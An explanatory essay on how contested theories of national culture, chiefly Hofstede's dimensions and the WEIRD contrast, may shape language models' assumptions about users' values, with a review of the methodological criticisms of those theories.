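# How contested social science theories shape language models' picture of human values

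## What it means for a theory to act as a model's default

Large language models learn about people from text that people wrote, including textbooks, papers and summaries of academic theories about how nations and political groups differ in what they value. Specialists dispute some of the best-known of these theories. Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions score each country on a handful of scales. The WEIRD contrast separates Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations from everyone else. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgment to a few separate concerns, such as care and loyalty. A model may learn one of these theories and later treat it as background fact about whoever asks it for advice.

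Suppose a user in Osaka asks an assistant whether to leave the family firm for a job elsewhere. The assistant replies that leaving could disturb the family's harmony and that the user should think about what they owe the group. This might be good advice, and plenty of people in Osaka would recognise the worry. But the user mentioned neither harmony nor duty to the group, and the mention of a Japanese city is the main thing in the conversation that suggests either concern.

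The case is invented, but a real experiment comes fairly close. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three assistants on behalf of users from ten countries. One user wants to drop the degree their parents chose, and another is an eldest child with a job offer abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of attitudes in many countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local answers. Japan was the only country where the advice was more group-oriented than the local answers, by 0.43 points. Even so, advice to Japanese users averaged between 3.5 and 3.9, on the individualist side of the midpoint, and four of the ten Japanese benchmarks were at the top of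 the scale, so the advice could only match them or score lower. Both dilemmas also mention the family's expectations, so an assistant that discusses duty is responding to what the user raised, whereas in the Osaka case the assistant introduced duty itself.

### Where a model's assumptions come from

Developers build an assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network guess the next word across an enormous collection of texts and adjust its internal weights to improve the guesses. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the finished network should favour "Paris", an example from Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). This procedure does not separate facts from habits of writing. Budding points out that a network learning what doctors are typically like might pick up being male alongside white coats and stethoscopes, because the stereotype recurs in the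 texts. In the same way, it could pick up the idea that Japanese employees put the group first.

In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models compare replies, and adjust the network to produce more replies like the preferred ones. This could weaken or strengthen an assumption left over from pretraining. Raters who enjoy answers that sound culturally informed might well reward the Osaka reply.

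A prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence in a particular case. For example, if a doctor knows that one patient in a thousand has a certain disease, that rate is the doctor's prior before any test comes back. A model's default prior about people is what it assumes about someone before it has evidence about them. The model uses this prior in value inference, which means working out what a person or group wants or cares about from what they say, what they do and what is known about them.

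Researchers have measured at least one such default. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries and compared the models' advice with each country's documented social norms. They also recorded the models' internal state just before each answer. Naming the United States changed that state less than naming any other country did, so a model given no country behaves roughly as if the user were American. When the prompt named the right country, the share of answers that fit the local norm rose by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points. Group information can therefore help a good deal, at least when answers are judged against a country's norms, but this benchmark doesn't test whether it helps with a particular person.

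Sometimes the model also infers the user's group. According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), models inferred users' gender or race from stereotyped cues, such as an interest in clothing design, and in some cases kept that inference after the user had stated a different identity.

### Knowing a theory, scoring on it and reasoning from it

A model may know a theory, get a certain score on its questionnaire, or use it as a premise about someone. This section is about the third, the only one that affects the Osaka user. The other two are at most evidence that the model uses the theory as a premise.

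Models have learned these theories, or at least their categories. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including the one for moral foundations. When asked which trait or value an item measures, the models averaged 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. They were much worse at reproducing the items, and their attempts resembled the originals about as closely as a one-line definition of the trait would. Stronger models could also pick answers that produced a requested score, with GPT-5 missing by about a tenth of a point per item. Some of this may be ordinary reading comprehension, since it is obvious what many items measure. Either way, models can use the theory's vocabulary, but it remains open whether they do when nobody has asked about the theory.

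A model's scores may not show how it pictures a country's values, or what its own values are. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models' results on Hofstede's dimensions with those of real countries. A prompt to answer as a Japanese person brought the models' scores 19% closer to Japan's overall, while the French version of the prompt moved them 14% further from France's. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution in interpreting such scores. It ranks the values of eight open models twice, once from questionnaire answers and once from the probability each model gave to various replies to real users' queries. Two versions of the same values questionnaire produced similar rankings (an average rank correlation of 0.74), but rankings from the longer version agreed poorly with those from the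 replies (0.31). People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with.

One result from the same experiment counts against suspecting the Osaka reply. Telling the models to take on a demographic identity shifted their questionnaire answers in human-like directions, but their replies showed no such shift. Jeripity Venkata's advice experiment supports the suspicion, because adding "I am from" and a country's name moved the advice of all three assistants towards the collectivist end, although for Claude the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

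*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a model using a theory as a premise. The researchers told small models to answer as people of various nationalities, and asked what emotion an event would cause and why. When the event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama-3.2-3B answered "shame" as a Chinese person, citing harmony and Confucian family unity, but "anxiety" about where the argument might lead as an American. The event description did not mention harmony. The researchers remark that some of the answers seem to "recite textbook values" and link the pattern to Hofstede's contrast between individualist and collectivist societies. However, telling a model to play a nationality is likely to produce stereotypes, and the reason it gives may not be what produced its answer.

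Budding distinguishes conforming to a rule from having tacit knowledge of it. A system conforms to a rule when its behaviour matches the rule. It has tacit knowledge of the rule only if some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. A program that sorts cats from dogs correctly conforms to a rule about pointed ears and to one about slit pupils, so its successes don't show which rule it relies on. Similarly, the Osaka reply conforms to the theory that Japan is collectivist, but this doesn't show that the theory produced the reply. To count as theory-borrowed reasoning, the claim about what the user wants has to come from an academic theory and not from evidence about that person or group, whether or not the reply names the theory.

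Researchers can get evidence about causes. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama-3.1-8B's access to a false norm they had put in its prompt, the share of answers that fitted the country's real norm rose from 18% to 58%, almost exactly the share when the prompt contained no norm. But a theory that a model absorbed from thousands of documents is much harder to find and switch off than a sentence at a known place in a prompt.

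### What the theories measure

Theories of group values use constructs, which are quantities that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from answers to several questions. To estimate individualism, for example, researchers might ask people how important free time is to them, or whose advice they take on marriage.

Researchers usually use factor analysis to get from the questions to the construct. They look for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why certain answers go together. If people who stress obedience to parents also tend to stress supporting them in old age, one factor may account for both. The researcher then has to name the factor, and either "collectivism" or "family loyalty" would fit those two answers. The choice matters when someone applies the result to how people relate to an employer, which "collectivism" would seem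 to cover and "family loyalty" would not.

In its simplest form the method treats a person's answer to a question as

x = τ + λf + e

where f is the person's level of the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the question reflects the factor, τ is the expected answer when f is zero, and e is everything else. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different populations. In this equation it means that λ and τ are the same for each of them. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how the factor relates to other things in each population. To compare averages they need equal τ as well, which is why the researchers in *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* tested for both before they looked at cultural differences. The failure is easy to picture. If people in one country avoid the words "strongly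 agree", two equally devoted children from different countries will get different scores. A ranking of countries built on such scores partly ranks habits of filling in forms.

We can infer little about one person from even a sound ranking of countries. Inferring something about an individual from a relation that holds only between group averages is called the ecological fallacy. McSweeney (2013) borrows the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its members are decisive. He adds that Hofstede and the researchers behind GLOBE, a later survey of national cultures, both warned against the fallacy. It is still a risk with their scales. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, point out that scales that rise and fall together across nations do not do so in the same way across individuals.

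A national average can still be a useful starting guess about an individual. If 60% of adults in a country say that a child should take over the family business, then 60% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a stranger from that country agrees. But when a scale exists only as a pattern among country averages, individuals may have no matching trait to guess.

### Contested and still useful

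A contested theory is one in wide use whose measurements, structure or generality specialists dispute with published evidence. This is a weaker claim than saying the theory has been refuted. The belief behind the Osaka reply, that the Japanese are collectivist, is an example. In *An Unsupported Common View*, Takano and Osaka (the surname is a coincidence) reviewed 15 studies that compared Japan with the United States on individualism–collectivism, a proposed scale of whether people put their own goals or their group's first. Fourteen did not support the view that the Japanese are more collectivist than Americans, and Takano and Osaka thought the remaining study had little to do with the ordinary meaning of individualism and collectivism. They reached the same conclusion again in 2018. Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, called that conclusion misguided and objected to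 the review's method. Vignoles, in *The "common view" and the "cultural binary"*, sided with Takano and Osaka and described the old view as "stubbornly persistent in the literature". A model that assumes the Japanese are collectivist is therefore repeating one side of an ongoing dispute rather than a known falsehood, probably without telling the user that the dispute exists.

A contested theory can also be a useful approximation, because a model without it would usually assume something else. The models that Arif and colleagues studied would otherwise assume the user was American. A scale that puts countries in roughly the right order may improve on that guess even if its label is wrong. How much harm it does then depends largely on whether the model drops the assumption once the user says something that doesn't fit it.

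### Values, preferences and welfare

"What the user wants" can refer to the user's values, preferences or welfare. Values are what a person holds important across many situations, preferences are which of the available options they would pick, and welfare is how well their life goes. The Osaka user might value loyalty to their parents but prefer to leave the firm, and either leaving or staying might be better for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a person's values but can't replace them. Preferences are also an unreliable guide to welfare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that they can be misinformed, or adaptive, meaning that people have limited their wishes to what seemed possible. For example, someone who has been told since childhood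 that they will inherit the firm may have stopped wanting anything else.

Post-training blurs these distinctions because developers collect preferences between replies in the hope of arriving at values. To test the connection, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in standard value questionnaires and to state which values should take priority in concrete situations. The questionnaire results only weakly predicted the concrete priorities, and people could reach similar answers from different values.

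A theory of one thing is often used as a theory of another. A survey finding that people in Japan rate harmony highly is about values in general. "You would rather stay" is a claim about a preference, and "you will be happier if you stay" is a claim about welfare. A model's reply can make all three claims in a couple of sentences, even though the survey, if sound, supports only the first.

### From theory to person

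The suspected route to the Osaka reply has four steps. Researchers publish a theory about national cultures. Textbooks, websites and later papers repeat it, and some of that becomes training text. The model forms an assumption about a group, such as Japanese people, from that text. When a user seems to belong to the group, the model infers what that person cares about. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A model could be trained on a great deal of Hofstede and form no strong assumption about Japan, or form one and not apply it when a person asks for help. The last step is the hardest to support because, as *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) puts it, a claim about a population "needs different evidence from a claim about an individual speaker".

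A model could also learn to associate Japan with collectivism without drawing on the academic theory. Cambridge Blog's *culture is destiny* (2024) traces the idea to a Western visitor of the 1880s, who insisted in a book that the Japanese lacked individuality, and to Ruth Benedict's post-war bestseller *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*. Both books came out decades before Hofstede's scores. Most people in Japan also firmly believe the idea, according to the book *Japanese Collectivism*. The model could easily have picked up "harmony" from travel writing, films or Japanese people's own descriptions of themselves, and Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to stereotypes, not theory. The theory and the stereotype predict the same reply to the Osaka question, so we can't tell from the reply which one the model relied on.

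## Cultural dimensions: the claims, the data and the criticisms

Hofstede based his theory on a staff survey that was not designed to measure culture. Between 1967 and 1973 IBM twice surveyed the employees of its national subsidiaries, asking what they wanted from a job, whether people were afraid to disagree with their boss and how often they felt nervous at work. Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who worked for the company, noticed stable differences between countries in the answers. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980) he argued that a handful of scores could summarise those differences. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) found that thousands of publications had cited the book each year for decades.

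### From a staff survey to country scores

Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries. He recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he first tried to analyse them person by person, and "after a long struggle" found that they made more sense when he compared countries' average answers. He then treated each country as a single case, and a factor was a set of questions whose national averages rose and fell together.

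Such a factor may not exist among individuals. Suppose workers in rich countries care more about both free time and challenging work than workers in poor countries do, but within every country the people who want free time tend to want an easy job. The two questions would form a single factor across countries, even though individuals' answers to them were negatively correlated within each country.

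Hofstede's individualism score came from a factor analysis of questions about work goals. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) lists the questions that ended up in the score. Wanting personal time, freedom in how to do the job and challenging tasks counted towards individualism. Wanting opportunities to develop skills, good physical working conditions and full use of one's skills counted towards collectivism. Yet Hofstede defined a collectivist society as one where people belong from birth to tight groups, often extended families, which protect them in exchange for "unquestioning loyalty". None of the six questions is about loyalty to a group, so naming the factor after individualism and collectivism took considerable interpretation.

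The 1980 book had four dimensions. In 1987, a team led by Michael Harris Bond in Hong Kong reported a fifth, from a survey that drew on advice from Chinese academics. The team called it Confucian work dynamism, and Hofstede adopted it as long-term orientation. Michael Minkov, who later became one of the model's main critics, found the sixth in World Values Survey data, and Hofstede accepted it as indulgence versus restraint.

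Researchers can measure the dimensions themselves using Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), or VSM13, which has four questions for each dimension.

| Dimension | Intended meaning of a high score | Topics of the four VSM13 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept unequal power | Being consulted by the boss; having a boss one can respect; subordinates' fear of contradicting the boss; avoiding structures with two bosses |
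| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family | Job security; time for personal or home life; a job that family and friends respect; interesting work |
| Masculinity | Society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material reward | Recognition for good performance; pleasant colleagues; a desirable area to live in; chances of promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | Feeling nervous; state of health; whether a good manager needs precise answers; whether employees may break company rules |
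| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and effort for the future | Doing a service to a friend; thrift; national pride; persistence |
| Indulgence | Society lets people act freely on the desire to enjoy life | Free time for fun; having few desires; happiness; whether anything stops people doing what they want |

*The American Ghost in the Machine* reprints the six scoring formulas. The one for individualism is

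individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

where m04 is a country's average answer to question 4, and so on. Respondents rate each goal from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance), so a larger number means they care less. The score therefore goes up when people care less about job security (question 4) than about personal time (1), and less about having a job their family and friends respect (9) than about interesting work (6). C is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range. It is the same for every country in a comparison, so it has no effect on the gaps between them.

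In one invented country, the averages are 1.9 for security, 1.6 for personal time, 2.6 for a respected job and 1.7 for interesting work, which gives 35 × 0.3 + 35 × 0.9 = 42, plus C. In a second, the averages in the same order are 1.5, 1.7, 2.2 and 1.8, which gives 35 × (−0.2) + 35 × 0.4 = 7, plus C. The first country scores 35 points higher on individualism. That gap would look dramatic on a chart from 0 to 100, although none of the four averages differs between the countries by more than 0.4 on a five-point scale.

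Subtracting one answer from another is useful because it cancels out a country's habit of calling everything important. But the formula cannot separate feelings about groups from feelings about the economy. If a recession hit the first country and its average for job security moved from 1.9 to 1.5, its individualism score would fall by 14 points, even if nobody there felt differently about their family.

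The scores are also meaningful only in comparison with each other. In a 2013 note on misuse of the questionnaire, Hofstede insisted that researchers compare only matched samples, meaning groups that are alike in everything measurable except nationality. Students in one country and IBM engineers in another will differ for reasons unrelated to culture, so he expected new samples to reproduce the differences between countries but not his published scores. Comparing a language model's answers with the published scores, as *The American Ghost in the Machine* does, breaks this rule.

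### Can IBM employees stand for a country?

In 2002 McSweeney published the best-known attack on Hofstede's method, part of which concerned sample sizes. The 100,000 questionnaires were spread very unevenly, with more than 1,000 respondents in only six of the countries and fewer than 200 in fifteen. The Arab figures that Hofstede added later rest, by his own count, on only 141 people from seven countries, including Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. He had left these countries out of the 1980 book because their samples were too small, then pooled them into one "Arabic-speaking region".

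McSweeney's deeper objection was to the inference from employees to nations. Hofstede reasoned that IBM staff in different countries shared an employer and did the same kinds of work, so nationality must explain any remaining differences in their average answers. This requires IBM's company culture to have been much the same everywhere, and its staff to have differed from their compatriots in the same way in each country. The second assumption seems doubtful, because around 1970 a job with an American computer company was probably more unusual in Karachi than in New York.

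Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had never needed samples that represented whole populations, because he was measuring differences between countries and any set of equivalent samples was enough for that. He conceded that nations might not be the best units for studying culture, but said they were usually the only ones available and "better than nothing".

Hofstede defended his scores mainly through validation, checking them against outside data. He first did this while teaching at a business school in Lausanne, where he gave some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries. None worked for IBM and all answered in English, yet the main country differences reappeared. This is decent evidence that the differences didn't come from IBM itself or from translation, though the sample averaged about 12 managers per country. His 1980 book listed about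 90 significant correlations between the scores and other national data, such as income inequality and spending on foreign aid. The 2001 edition listed more than 400.

These many correlations are weaker support than they seem. National wealth correlates with hundreds of other things about a country, so any score that tracks wealth will correlate with many of them too. A list of successful comparisons also leaves out how many failed. Hofstede himself reported that replications usually confirmed most but not all of the dimensions, and that different replications confirmed different ones. McSweeney and his co-authors (2016) later tested predictions drawn from the theory and reported that the predictions failed.

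Hofstede's title, which says that dimensions don't exist, was a concession of sorts. He wrote that culture and values don't exist either. Researchers invent such constructs because they help explain what people do, and should drop them when they no longer help. This is a reasonable standard, and under it, later attempts to reproduce the scores matter more than the argument about who was in the original sample.

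### The trouble with the 2013 questionnaire

Gerlach and Eriksson tried one of the larger reproductions. They put the VSM13 questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence to 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, and looked first at whether the four questions on each scale belong together. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For standardised answers it is

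α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them, here across countries. Researchers commonly want an alpha above 0.7, which for four questions takes an average correlation of about 0.37. The original 1980 scales had cleared that bar, with 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance.

| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with the published Hofstede scores | Correlation with pooled scores from 2000–2010 studies |
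|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 | not available |

An alpha of 0.04 means that the individualism questions have an average correlation of about 0.01. How much a country's respondents value job security says almost nothing about how much they value a job that impresses their family. Answers to the power distance questions tend to be negatively correlated. The resulting scores also agree poorly with those printed in textbooks.

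Hofstede had already answered an earlier version of this complaint. Spector, Cooper and Sparks had found poor and sometimes negative alphas for the 1994 questionnaire in 23 countries. He replied that other data had established the validity of the scores, so the scales must be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the result. The argument about matching doesn't help much here, because young female students are a fairly well-matched group and the alphas for them are only a little better. The samples were also at least somewhat representative, since Gerlach and Eriksson's country averages on a separate measure of how much people value autonomy correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey.

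An index can be useful even if its parts don't move together, as a price index is when bread prices rise and phone prices fall. But its scores then have to agree with some other measure to show that they are valid, and scores from the 2013 questions mostly don't. Hofstede's evidence of validity was for scores from the IBM questions, which were largely different. Only one of the four power distance questions from 2013, about having two bosses, resembles an original IBM question. It also correlated best with the published scores, at 0.54.

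So the study is much stronger evidence against the current questionnaire than against the 1980 scores. A 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found that replications matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, though the match weakened over time. Gerlach and Eriksson suggest that journals may have been less willing to publish failures to replicate, which would have made the match look closer than it was, but they could not test this.

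Two of the other dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity, failed to replicate even with different questions in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021). The study used nationally representative surveys of work goals and stress at work, with more than 50,000 respondents in 47 countries. Both dimensions are still used. For example, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes training language models with multiple-choice questions built on all six dimensions.

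### Most of the variation is within countries

A national average is more useful for guessing one person's values when differences within countries are small compared with differences between national averages. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries.

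Other estimates of country's role are much smaller. Hofstede's own book put country's share of the variance in survey answers at 4.2%, and a re-analysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang put it between 1% and 7%. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites a figure of 1.2% from a review of research on individualism and collectivism.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things. Taras and colleagues used the averages of whole samples, such as a group of Turkish managers or Canadian students. Averaging removes the differences between people in the same sample, so 20% probably overstates how much country matters for a person's underlying values. The 4.2% refers to individual answers, which include the noise in one person's answer to one question on one day. That noise counts as variation within a country, so 4.2% is probably too low.

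Suppose individualism follows a bell curve, and we pick one person at random from a country one standard deviation above the average country and another from a country one standard deviation below. If country accounts for 20% of the variance, the person from the higher-scoring country will be the more individualist of the two about 76% of the time. If it accounts for 4.2%, that falls to about 62%, where chance would give 50%. With either figure, country is useful for a first guess about someone, but it wouldn't justify telling the Osaka user what they owe the group.

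Hofstede would have agreed with that last point. He wrote that cultures "are not king-size individuals", and according to the online Geert Hofstede exhibition, he treated countries only as a convenient stand-in for societies. However, he cited a review of 180 studies that used his framework, 100 of which had applied national dimensions to individuals, and warned that this can lead to stereotyping.

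There are still reasons to expect nationality to carry some information about values. Schools, laws and media are mostly national, and for most of history few people crossed borders. Taras and colleagues accept these points but conclude that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes, or of free and oppressed societies, than about the cultures of countries. If they are right, knowing that a user is a nurse may tell an assistant more about the user's values than knowing the user's nationality.

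### Is Japan collectivist?

Individualism–collectivism is the most popular and most disputed of the dimensions. In the IBM data, the United States scored 91 for individualism and Japan 46, which fits what most people already believed about the two countries, but much of the later evidence does not fit that belief.

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, pooled studies that measured individualism and collectivism separately, so a group could score high on both. European Americans were on average more individualist and less collectivist than other groups. But they were not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, or more individualist than African Americans or Latinos. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese were both much less individualist and much more collectivist than European Americans. Gerlach and Eriksson quote the review's criticism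 that researchers had defined the contrast in "overly broad and diffuse ways".

Takano and Osaka's reviews, described in the previous section, point to the same conclusion about Japan. In their first review, they set aside only Hofstede's own study, which asked about training and working conditions, because they judged that it had little to do with the ordinary meaning of collectivism.

Defenders of the common view explain the missing difference by pointing out that people tend to rate themselves against those around them. A Japanese respondent who is more independent than her neighbours may call herself independent, even if she would seem quite group-minded in Chicago. Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in 2002 and argued that it can hide real differences between countries. It is a serious problem for studies that compare self-ratings, and it makes their failure to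 find a difference less conclusive. But anyone who sets the self-ratings aside needs other evidence that the Japanese are collectivist, and studies of behaviour have not clearly provided it. Takano and Sogon (2008) had Japanese students judge the length of lines after members of their own university club had deliberately given wrong answers. The students went along with the group no more often than Americans typically do among strangers.

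A different response is to give up the single scale. Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy*, surveyed people in more than 30 nations and separated seven ways of being independent or interdependent. One is whether people make their own decisions or are open to others' influence, and another is whether they say what they think or keep the peace. A society can be at the independent end of one and the interdependent end of another, and the Western samples were not consistently at the independent end. For the Osaka user, this would mean that caring about harmony at home doesn't settle whether they want to choose their own career.

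Latin America is perhaps the clearest case that does not fit a single scale from individualism to collectivism. Krys and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the "Cultural Binary"*, point out that Latin American societies endorse collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asian societies, while most forms of independent selfhood are at least as strong there as in the West. Such a scale cannot represent a person who is devoted to her family and also likes to stand out and speak her mind.

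Minkov's revision keeps a single scale but rebuilds it from a 2015 survey of 55 countries and World Values Survey answers for 47 more. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, the scale has three parts: conformism, social ascendancy (roughly, the pursuit of status and power) and exclusionism (reserving favours for one's own group). The main contrast on the new scale is between north and south, with north-western Europe the most individualist and Africa, the Middle East and South Asia the most collectivist. East Asian countries moved to the middle or beyond, close to the United States.

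This has left two sets of individualism scores online under nearly the same name. In October 2023 the consultancy then known as Hofstede Insights replaced its old scores with Minkov's, and The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* now credits the latest set to a study done under Minkov's guidance. Hofstede's own website still has the IBM scores. His son, who maintains the site, thinks the revised model should not carry his father's name. Japan therefore appears far more collectivist than the United States on one site and about equally collectivist on the other.

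### What survives

The two sets of scores still correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries, so the revision changed East Asia's scores a lot but largely preserved the overall ranking. Relative positions also seem to be stable over time. In *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn (2015) rebuilt the dimensions from World Values Survey data for two birth cohorts. They found that societies have become more individualist on average, but the distances between pairs of countries have hardly changed. This partly answers the objection that data from around 1970 must be obsolete, at least for judging which of two countries is more individualist.

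None of the criticisms removes the link between individualism and national wealth either. The usual explanation is that money makes people less dependent on relatives and neighbours for help, so they are freer to live as they choose. Hofstede cautioned that his correlations didn't establish causes, and individualism could instead make countries richer, or each could contribute to the other. The link also means that someone who knows a country is rich already has a good part of the information in its individualism score, so the score adds less. And if dependence on relatives is what matters, a user's own finances should be a better guide to how individualist they are than their country's wealth.

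Minkov merged power distance into individualism because the two are statistically indistinguishable across countries, and he recommended dropping uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. His model has only two dimensions, individualism and a reworked version of long-term orientation.

### The rival schemes

Hofstede's main competitors also score countries, but they survey different people and ask different questions. GLOBE, a project led by Robert House, surveyed middle managers in food processing, finance and telecoms in 62 societies. It measured each of nine dimensions twice, once for how things are in the respondent's society and once for how they should be, which made 18 scales. In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) re-analysed the results, found five factors instead, and suggested that the 18 scales reflected the researchers' thinking more than the respondents'.

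Shalom Schwartz surveyed schoolteachers and university students about basic values. He separated the country level from the individual level, which users of Hofstede often confuse. He compares countries on contrasts such as autonomy versus embeddedness, which concerns how far people see themselves as part of a group, and uses a separate list of ten values for individuals, including security, tradition and self-direction. The survey institute GESIS recommends centring a person's scores on these ten values when comparing priorities, which normally means subtracting that person's average rating across all the questions. Someone who rates everything as important then scores above zero only on the values they rate above their own average. Schwartz's scheme is the best suited of these to describing a person, provided that person has answered the questions.

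Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey, which samples whole adult populations and so avoids relying on one company or profession. Their map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and largely concerns religion, family and authority. The other runs from survival values (a concern with physical and economic security) to self-expression values (a concern with tolerance and having a say). Rich countries tend to score high on both.

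The schemes can give conflicting results even for dimensions with the same name. In Hofstede's IBM data, Singapore has the lowest uncertainty avoidance score and Greece has the highest. On GLOBE's uncertainty avoidance scale for current practices, Singapore has one of the highest scores and Greece one of the lowest. Across countries generally, the two scales are negatively correlated.

The questions explain most of this. Hofstede's scale includes how often people feel nervous, so it partly measures stress. GLOBE asked managers whether their society stresses order and has clear rules for most situations. People who live with reliable rules may have little to be nervous about, while people with unpredictable institutions may be tense and wish for more order. GLOBE's data fit that reading, because its scale of how things should be matches Hofstede's more closely than its scale of how things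 are. So Greeks avoid uncertainty in the sense that they find it stressful, but not in the sense that they live by strict rules. Advice to a Greek user about a risky career move could depend on which meaning the adviser had picked up.

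## WEIRD: from a warning about samples to a division of humanity

Unlike the work of Hofstede and his rivals, which compared countries, the WEIRD contrast began as a complaint about psychologists who mostly tested students at their own universities and then wrote about "people". Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that psychologists take nearly all their data from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. When researchers give the same task to people elsewhere, the Western sample is often at or near one end of the range. Such a sample is therefore a poor basis for claims about humans in general, perhaps worse than one from a society picked at random.

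"The weirdest people in the world?" cites a 2008 count by Arnett to show how narrow the samples were. The count covered the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of the people studied, 68% were from the United States and 96% were from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person outside the West.

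The claim that Western samples are unusual is separate, and Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) called it the more controversial of the two. It depends on results from other populations. Henrich and colleagues left out research on personal values, including Hofstede's, because everyone already expected values to differ between societies, and they wanted to test things psychologists had assumed to be universal. Most of their review is therefore not evidence about what people in other countries want, though it does cover moral reasoning and how people think of themselves.

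### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player gets a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. They split the money as proposed if the second player accepts; if not, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. Yet players in industrialised countries, mostly undergraduates, typically offer 40–50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took this as evidence of a sense of fairness that evolved in all humans.

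Teams of researchers then ran the game and related ones in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the second round, which covered 15 societies, only the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made higher average offers than American adults. In a version where the second player cannot refuse, Americans gave the most, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia gave. People in some of the smallest societies made low offers and accepted them. In almost half of the societies, people also became more willing to refuse an offer as it rose above an equal split, which American undergraduates don't do.

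Henrich and colleagues imagine theorists of human evolution who had only Tsimane data. These theorists would have explained low offers in economic games as human nature and never needed to explain fairness. How much a population trades in markets and whether it belongs to a world religion were better predictors of high offers.

It is less clear that the game measures how much people value fairness. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggest that players in different places may interpret the situation differently. One player might see the money as a joint reward, and another as a lucky find that belongs to whoever holds it. They could care equally about fairness and still make very different offers.

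### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The other famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with ordinary arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line with the arrowheads reversed. In a study published in 1966, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested 16 groups of people. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when the shorter-looking one was about a fifth longer, the largest effect in any group. The illusion had no detectable effect on San foragers of the Kalahari. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among right-angled walls learn to read such arrowheads as corners.

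Amir and Firestone (2025) call this explanation "almost certainly false" in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. Some other animals also see the illusion. It works with curves or dots in place of straight lines, and by touch, including for people blind from birth. Nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, had been blind since infancy until surgeons removed their cataracts. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine showed the illusion on every version.

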